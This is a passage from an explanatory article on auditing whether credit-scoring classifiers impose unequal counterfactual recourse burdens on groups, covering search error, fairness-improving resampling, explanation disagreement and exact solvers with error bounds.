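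In a logistic regression, raising a numerical feature moves the score smoothly, so the nearest counterfactual usually lies right at the threshold, and a large decision margin suggests that the search went too far. The average margin gap was 0.200, which is large given that a score between 0 and 1 can exceed a threshold of 0.5 by at most 0.5. If the figure is right, some searches pushed the unprivileged groups much further past the threshold than the other groups. This does not prove that the search caused the gap, because the score of a tree-based model changes in jumps, and even its nearest counterfactual can have a large margin.

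### Whether fairer decisions bring fairer recourse

Cavus and Yardimci also tested three ways of making a classifier's decisions fairer by changing its training data. Reweighting gives some combinations of group and outcome more influence. Uniform resampling repeats records from underrepresented groups. Preferential resampling duplicates or removes people close to the decision boundary.

They judged predictive fairness by two ratios, each dividing the unprivileged group's approval rate by the privileged group's. One ratio covers everyone, and the other covers only people whose true outcome was good. They accepted values between 0.80 and 1.25, a range they took from an American guideline on hiring. The results for logistic regression show that a method can improve one ratio while worsening the other.

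| Data and ratio | Before | Reweighting | Preferential resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, everyone | 1.78 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| FICO, good outcome | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Taiwan, everyone | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Taiwan, good outcome | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Adult, everyone | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Adult, good outcome | 0.93 | 1.31 | 1.77 |

In the Adult data, preferential resampling nearly equalised the overall rates, but women with high incomes then got the favourable prediction 1.77 times as often as men with high incomes. The FICO ratio of 1.78 is also odd. Taken at face value, it means the classifier approved the "unprivileged" group, people with short credit histories, more often than the others. Either this group was not at a disadvantage, or the paper counted the unfavourable outcome as the positive one.

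Recourse did not always improve when these ratios did. On average across all models and searches, reweighting raised the distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and uniform resampling raised it to 0.0125. Preferential resampling reduced the gap in the decision margin from 0.200 to 0.0925, while reweighting increased it to 0.234 and uniform resampling to 0.270. Cavus and Yardimci concluded that predictive fairness does not guarantee recourse fairness and that preferential resampling can improve both.

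Their first conclusion is correct, but van Rosmalen and colleagues' example of invented applicants with equal approval rates and unequal burdens was already enough to prove it. The new experiment adds evidence about what common methods do in practice, but the effects are small. In the Taiwanese data, which have 23 features, an increase of 0.0045 in Gower distance equals about a tenth of one feature's range. The case for preferential resampling is weaker still, because the test found no significant difference between the methods in the decision margin (p = 0.580).

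The rise in the distance gap also has several possible causes. Reweighting may have moved the boundary away from rejected members of the unprivileged group. But the average distance among rejected members can also rise because the classifier now approves those who were closest, as in the earlier example of the more generous lender. Reweighting almost doubled women's relative approval rate in the Adult data, so this may well have happened there. Search error could have risen too. Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting pushes the boundary into regions with few records, where a look-up and NICE have the most trouble finding a close counterfactual.

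An auditor could separate these causes by using an exact solver to measure distances only for people whom both the old and the new classifier reject. Keeping the same people removes the effect of newly approved applicants, and the solver removes search error, so any remaining change comes from the boundary.

### When explanations disagree

Different search methods can give the same person different advice. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2023) argues that this variety is useful in some settings but can cause conflict between the people involved. A bank that chooses the method can pick the explanation that suits it best. One search might recommend a change that reveals the classifier's use of a sensitive feature, while another recommends a higher income. Both explanations are valid, and an applicant who sees only the second has no reason to suspect discrimination.

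An auditor can't tell from published comparisons which method to trust. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) observes that papers introducing a new method generally show it beating older ones on selected measures. The choice is easier when measuring burden than when giving advice, because if two valid counterfactuals satisfy the same rules, the one at the shorter distance is the better estimate of the minimum, whichever method found it.

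Disagreement between models would remain even if every search were exact. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk et al., 2020) derives an upper limit on the cost of counterfactuals when several classifiers perform almost equally well. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious how to determine a person's counterfactual when equally good models differ.

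The gap measured in an audit therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the first gives groups A and B burdens of 0.10 and 0.14, while the second gives both groups 0.12. A lender who uses the first model cannot claim that accuracy requires the gap, and a lender who passed an audit with the second cannot rely on that result after retraining. The auditor should test the model that makes the decisions and repeat the audit when it changes.

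A developer can also build a model in a way that hides a gap in burden from an audit.

### Equal decisions for different reasons

A model can make equal decisions for two groups while relying on different features for each. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give the example of two applicants with nearly identical finances who both get a loan, one mainly because of credit score and income and the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, and neither would burden, which counts only rejected people.

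To detect such cases, Popoola and Sheppard pair each person with the most similar member of the other group who had the same true outcome. They call this match a counterfactual, although it is a real person and the model may give both people the same decision. They judge similarity only by features that ought to matter for credit, such as income and credit history. They then check whether the two people's scores have similar explanations, using integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among its features by comparing the applicant with a reference case.

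The choice of reference case, like search error, can create a difference that isn't in the model. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the counterpart earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the reference is each person's own group average, their incomes contribute 10 and 7 units, so income seems to count for less in the second group even if the model weighs it identically for both. If the reference is the first group's average for both, the contributions are 10 and 12 units, which reflects the real difference in income. Popoola and Sheppard therefore use the same reference for both people in a pair.

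On German Credit, Adult, American mortgage data and synthetic data, they found substantial differences in reasoning in models trained for fair outcomes. Adding a penalty for such differences during training reduced them considerably but lowered performance modestly. The method needs the model's gradients, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use it. Small groups are a problem here too, because they offer fewer potential counterparts. The pairs are therefore less alike, and that alone may give their scores different explanations. Popoola and Sheppard let the user reject pairs that are too far apart.

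### Checks an auditor can make

Running the search several times for the same person gives a lower bound on its average error. If three runs find distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, the smallest possible distance is at most 0.10, so the average error is at least 0.023. Comparing this bound between groups shows whether the search is less reliable for one of them. But if every run gets stuck at the same poor answer, the results will agree and the error will go unnoticed.

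Running the search for longer can reveal some of these cases. If the gap is 0.04 after 100 generations, 0.02 after 200 and 0.015 after 400, much of the first figure was search error, and some error may remain in the last. An auditor who doubles the number of generations twice and sees little change in the gap can be more confident, though not certain, that it comes from the classifier.

A better safeguard is to run several different searches and keep the best result for each person. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, use a similar method to choose advice. They pool the answers of several methods, then discard those that are invalid, break the rules on allowed changes, or are dominated by another answer. Removing the dominated answers cut the number of candidates by about 80 per cent. From the rest,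 they pick the best compromise between several aims. An auditor measuring burden can use the same pool but should pick the valid answer with the shortest distance, which is never longer than the shortest one found by any single search in the pool.

Both groups should also get the same search budget, including the same number of runs and the same limit on queries. For look-ups and NICE, the auditor should draw an equal number of approved people from each group as possible matches, so that the larger group doesn't get more chances to find a close one. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal errors, because people further from approval may need a longer search. It is therefore still worth checking whether the distances in each group have stopped falling.

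Exact solvers can measure the error directly if the model is small enough and the auditor has access to its structure. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) tested a new solver on ten datasets. With forests of 100 trees, each up to five levels deep, the median time per person was 3.4 seconds on German Credit and 4.6 seconds on the Adult data. At that speed, checking 100 people from the Adult data would take about eight minutes. For larger forests, a version of counterfactual maps with a limited budget reduced preparation time on one dataset from almost two hours to three minutes, using 1,000 trees of up to ten levels. It still proved that every counterfactual it returned was the nearest.

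The solver and the genetic algorithm must follow the same rules for their results to be comparable. Without a plausibility rule, only 68 per cent of the solver's nearest counterfactuals on German Credit passed a test that screens out unusual records. A genetic algorithm that avoids such records will seem to make larger changes than necessary, when it is solving a harder problem than the solver. Adding the plausibility rule raised the solver's median time on these data to 12 seconds.

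An auditor with only black-box access can train a small forest on similar data and run both the exact method and the genetic algorithm on it. If the genetic algorithm overshoots by 8 per cent for women and 9 per cent for men on that forest, search error is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 per cent in the real audit. This is weaker evidence than an exact result, though, because the real classifier may be harder to search.

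Even a solver that runs out of time can be useful. Some report the best counterfactual found so far together with a distance below which they have proved that none exists. Let $\bar U$ be a group's average found distance and $\bar L$ its average proven lower limit. For the people in the audit, the true gap must then satisfy

$$\bar L_B-\bar U_A\;\le\;B_B-B_A\;\le\;\bar U_B-\bar L_A$$

If group A's average lies between 0.10 and 0.11 and group B's between 0.12 and 0.14, group B's burden is 0.01 to 0.04 higher, however badly the search performed.

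These limits cover search error but not sampling error, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval. It should be for the signed difference, without a floor at zero. The auditor can allow for both kinds of error by calculating the interval for the smallest gap the limits allow, $\bar L_B-\bar U_A$. An estimate of 0.01 is inconclusive with 50 people per group, as calculated earlier, but with 800 per group the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.015, so neither search error nor chance is likely to explain the gap.
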